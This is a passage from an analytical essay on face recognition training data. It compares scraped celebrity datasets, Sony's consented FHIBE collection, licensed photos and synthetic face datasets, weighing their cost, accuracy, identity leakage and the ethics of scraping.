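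The argument that bias tests need scraped celebrity photos is weak, because those photos would not obviously be better than FHIBE's. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025) reports that CASIA-WebFace, a widely used set of faces from IMDb, is 84.5% Caucasian and 1.6% Indian. Researchers who use scraped pictures also usually have to guess people's ancestry, whereas FHIBE's participants stated their own.

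Synthetic faces can help compare face recognition networks. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ranked 24 networks on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The two best synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, averaged 0.87 against the real ones. ControlFace10k, which its makers designed for evaluation, averaged −0.52, so it tended to rank the better networks lower. A laboratory that chooses its synthetic dataset well can use it to tell which of two networks is better. It should not use synthetic faces to decide how similar two faces must be before a border gate opens, because similarity scores still differ between synthetic and real faces, as *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration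 in Face Recognition* (2026) points out.

### What it would cost to train on volunteers

FHIBE cannot replace a scraped training set because Sony collected it for evaluating and reducing bias, and it is far too small. CASIA-WebFace, which is modest by current standards, has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, or 48 times as many images as FHIBE. WebFace260M has about 25,000 times as many as FHIBE.

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for the 28,703 images it collected for FHIBE, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more for checking, legal work and a data platform. At $10.75 an image, a dataset the size of CASIA-WebFace collected with consent would cost $5.3 million, and one the size of WebFace42M, the cleaned part of WebFace260M, would cost about $450 million. The cost could be higher, because Sony kept only 36% of the images it bought, or lower, because a training set does not need FHIBE's elaborate labels.

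Collecting images with consent has become cheaper, though. The US government's FERET project in the 1990s cost about $460 per image produced, while FHIBE cost about $74 per image released, excluding the time of the roughly 25 staff who worked on it. Few university laboratories could afford $5.3 million, but a company that sells recognition software to airports might.

### Whose permission a licence carries

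Licensed photographs seem an easier way to get permission, but for FFHQ and Multi-Task Faces that permission came from the photographers, not necessarily from the people pictured. FFHQ contains only Flickr portraits with permissive licences, and *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, calls it a significant step towards using data acquired with consent.

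Sony required everyone pictured to sign a consent form and the copyright owner to sign a separate agreement. A picture agency can usually supply the copyright owner's permission, but it can supply the subject's only if that person signed a release broad enough to cover machine learning. A professional model may well have signed a release, but an actor photographed on a red carpet normally has not.

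A company could therefore build a properly licensed training set by buying pictures of models who signed releases that mention machine learning, if it could get enough pictures of each person.

### Making faces of people who do not exist

Synthetic datasets avoid the need to ask anyone, at least in principle. One method uses computer graphics, as in films and video games. Microsoft released DigiFace-1M about three years after it took down MS-Celeb-1M. It started from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented. Software combined and varied these to produce new heads, added hair, glasses and clothes, and rendered each head in different poses and lighting. The dataset has 1.22 million images, with 72 of each of 10,000 invented people and five of each of another 100,000. A project using similar graphics put the cost of rendering at $7,200 per 100,000 images. The drawback is that the faces look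 artificial.

Most recent datasets use generative models instead. The details vary, but a typical procedure is this:

1. Train a generator on real photographs. For each one, give the generator a face template computed by an existing recognition network, so that it learns to draw the face that goes with a template.
2. Choose a new template that belongs to none of the people in the training data. This defines an invented person.
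3. Generate many pictures from that template, varying the pose, age and lighting.
4. Discard pictures that do not look like the invented person or look too much like a real one.

The recognition network learns only from these synthetic pictures, but the generator was trained on photographs of real people in step 1, and so was the network that computed the templates.

### How well the substitutes work

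Vidal and colleagues trained the same type of network on several real and synthetic datasets. The first column of results below is average accuracy on five standard tests: Labeled Faces in the Wild, two tests with difficult poses (CPLFW and CFP-FP) and two with large age gaps (CALFW and AgeDB). The second is the share of true matches the network found on a harder test, IJB-C, when it was allowed to mistake only one in 10,000 pairs of different people for the same person.

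| Training set | Real faces behind it | Five tests | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | Scraped celebrities | 97.28% | 96.67% |
| Arc2Face (synthetic) | WebFace42M | 95.99% | 92.66% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | Scraped from IMDb | 94.74% | 86.66% |
| DCFace (synthetic) | CASIA-WebFace and FFHQ | 92.89% | 83.56% |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | Glint360K, through a pretrained network | 92.72% | 56.16% |

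The five easier tests make the synthetic datasets look closer to the real ones than they are. On those tests, the network trained on Vec2Face is only two points behind the one trained on CASIA-WebFace. On IJB-C, it missed 44% of true matches, against 13% for CASIA-WebFace and 3% for WebFace4M. Arc2Face did much better, but its generator was trained on about 42 million scraped pictures, so it still depends on scraping.

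Datasets that relied less on celebrities did worse. DigiFace-1M averaged 79.40% on the five tests, and DisCo, whose generator was trained on FFHQ's Flickr portraits, reached 88.86%.

Making synthetic datasets larger reduces some of their shortfall in accuracy. In *Beyond Real Faces*, a review of published results, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found no synthetic dataset that beat CASIA-WebFace with about the same number of images. The closest, VariFace, averaged 94.11% accuracy, against 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace. With 6 million images, VariFace reached 95.67%, but it still trailed the large scraped datasets. On the three tests that allowed a comparison, a network trained on VariFace had an error rate of 2.78%, against 0.86% for one trained on Glint360K, which has 17 million real images. VariFace's developers have not released it, and they trained its generator on CASIA-WebFace.

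*SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes the gap as significant and offers a partial explanation. A template contains traces of lighting, expression and skin texture as well as identity, so the generator learns to tie those traces to the invented person. Some looks then appear far more often than in real photographs. Mi, Zhou and colleagues rotate each template in a random direction during training so that the generator cannot rely on the traces. The simplest version raised recognition accuracy by 1.37 points.

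### The real faces behind the artificial ones

Using synthetic faces often moves the scraping to an earlier stage. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) lists the real data behind nine synthetic datasets. Seven of them depended on scraped celebrity pictures, either to train the generator or to train the network that supplied the templates. One of the seven, Digi2Real, used a generator to make the invented people in DigiFace-1M look more natural. This raised accuracy on the five tests from about 83% to 88%, but the generator had been trained on celebrity pictures from WebFace42M and CelebA, as well as on FFHQ.

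Even rules against using real face pictures labelled by person can fail to exclude them. The organisers of the SDFR competition barred entrants from using such pictures, which excluded generators trained on CASIA-WebFace but allowed those trained on FFHQ. Every team used at least part of the IDiff-Face dataset. Its generator was trained only on FFHQ, but its templates came from a network trained on MS1MV2, the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

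Researchers disagree about which source data is acceptable. Mi and colleagues give CASIA-WebFace as an example of "legally compliant" data, whereas *Beyond Real Faces* calls it legally and ethically questionable because its makers collected it without consent. The second description is better supported, since passing an actor's scraped portrait through a generator does not obtain the actor's consent.

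An artificial face may also look like a real person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared every image in six synthetic datasets with every image used to train its generator. They took the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset and had several people look at them. After setting aside pictures of children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart, they found convincing matches in all six datasets. The makers of one of these, DCFace, had already removed images too similar to the training data, but some remained.

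Judging by similarity scores alone is much less reliable. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* used this method and found that every image in a dataset called SynFace appeared to match someone in CASIA-WebFace, which SynFace's makers had never used. This is probably partly because the threshold counted one in a thousand pairs of strangers as a match, so a face compared with 494,414 others would match nearly 500 of them by chance. The results also varied greatly with the network used to score similarity, with 0.3% of HyperFace's images matching someone in CelebA under one network and 97.4% under another.

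Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore asked whether artificial faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. For each synthetic image they found the most similar real one, and for each real image the most similar picture of a different person. Their measure, Scaled Overlap, is

SO = 100 × ∫ *f*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) *F*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) d*x*,

where *f*<sub>S</sub> is the distribution of the synthetic images' scores and *F*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) is the share of real images that score below *x*. It amounts to the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen synthetic image has a closer match than a randomly chosen real one. A result of 50 means the artificial faces are no closer to real people than strangers are to one another, and higher results point to leakage.

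Three of the nine datasets showed leakage: CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet. All three came from generators trained on CASIA-WebFace. In CemiFace, the worst case, the main problem was that invented people resembled real ones. Copying of particular photographs was a much smaller problem. Most synthetic images drew on several real people rather than one, which should reassure most of the actors in the source data, though not the few whom a synthetic face closely resembles.

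Traces of the source data can also survive in the trained network. In *Have I Seen You?* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained eleven networks on eleven synthetic datasets and measured how each network spread out the faces in various collections. They identified the synthetic training set every time. For six of the eleven, they also picked out, from seven candidates, a real dataset used to build the generator. Guessing would have been right about twice. Identifying a dataset this way does an actor little harm, because it doesn't reveal a person.

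Synthetic datasets still have a clear advantage for the people in the source data, because strangers who download invented faces mostly cannot use them to look up real people. If one laboratory keeps the scraped pictures and releases only artificial ones, far fewer strangers get copies of the actor's face. That is a good reason to prefer synthetic data, but the laboratory still has to justify scraping the originals.

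### Whether a shortfall in accuracy justifies scraping

A defender of scraping can fairly say that the alternatives do not yet work as well. Volunteers are expensive, software trained on the consented scans performs poorly, and the best generators also depend on scraped faces. Errors in recognition software also harm people, such as a traveller stopped at a border or a man arrested because of a false match. If WebFace4M leads to fewer errors than any substitute, the substitutes are not "just as effective", and the necessity test seems to favour the scraper.

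How much accuracy matters depends on who is doing the work. A university group testing whether its new training method beats an old one can often run both on the same synthetic dataset. It does not need the most accurate network, although it may want to confirm that the result holds for real faces. A company that sells to border agencies needs high accuracy, but it can better afford to pay volunteers. The case for scraping is strongest for a laboratory that has little money but must match the best commercial systems, which was roughly the Oxford team's position when it built VGGFace.

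Scraping faces or downloading an old dataset needs a better reason today than it once did, because there are more alternatives. In 2015 the Oxford team could not have generated 2,622 convincing people, and SynFace, from 2021, still averaged only 68% on the five tests.

Critics can reply that convenience for researchers does not create a permission. A biographer may not take letters from a widow's desk, even if he can't write a good book without them. A defender would say that press photographs are more like published interviews, which the biographer may quote without asking. Need alone doesn't make the photographs free to use, and if the defender's comparison holds, researchers never had to show a need for them.

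Need can still be the deciding factor when the case against a use is weak. American ethics boards may waive consent for some low-risk studies that could not practicably be done without the waiver, but only if the study meets other conditions, including protection for participants' rights and welfare. A small, closed dataset of adult performers might merit similar treatment if its makers had tried the alternatives and could show where those fell short. The makers of the main celebrity datasets explained why they wanted more data, but they did not report trying to recruit the people on their lists.

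### Recognising a particular politician

The argument that scraping is necessary is strongest when the task is to recognize particular public figures. Photos of volunteers and synthetic faces won't help a reporter identify politicians at a lobbyist's parties, or help a historian find one minister in fifty years of uncaptioned news film.

Any justification based on public-figure status covers fewer pictures than one might expect, because a network can recognise people it never trained on. A reporter identifying politicians needs only a gallery with a few good portraits of each, and a historian needs some from different decades because faces age. Neither needs hundreds of pictures per person or a new training set of politicians. The network must be trained on faces, but these could be volunteers' faces.

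Freely licensed pictures may not be enough for this task. Haffar and colleagues trained a network to name the 240 celebrities in the checked version of Multi-Task Faces, with about 22 pictures of each, and it was right 79.87% of the time. At that accuracy, a reporter would have to check a name before printing it. A network already trained on far more faces would probably do better with the same pictures.

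The task a dataset maker chooses can also make scraping necessary. Microsoft set out to recognise a million celebrities, which nobody could do without pictures of them. An app that names actors for fans needs the actors' faces as much as the reporter needs the politicians'. But the app's makers can ask the actors' agents first and leave out anyone who refuses, while the reporter can't ask without warning the people she is investigating.
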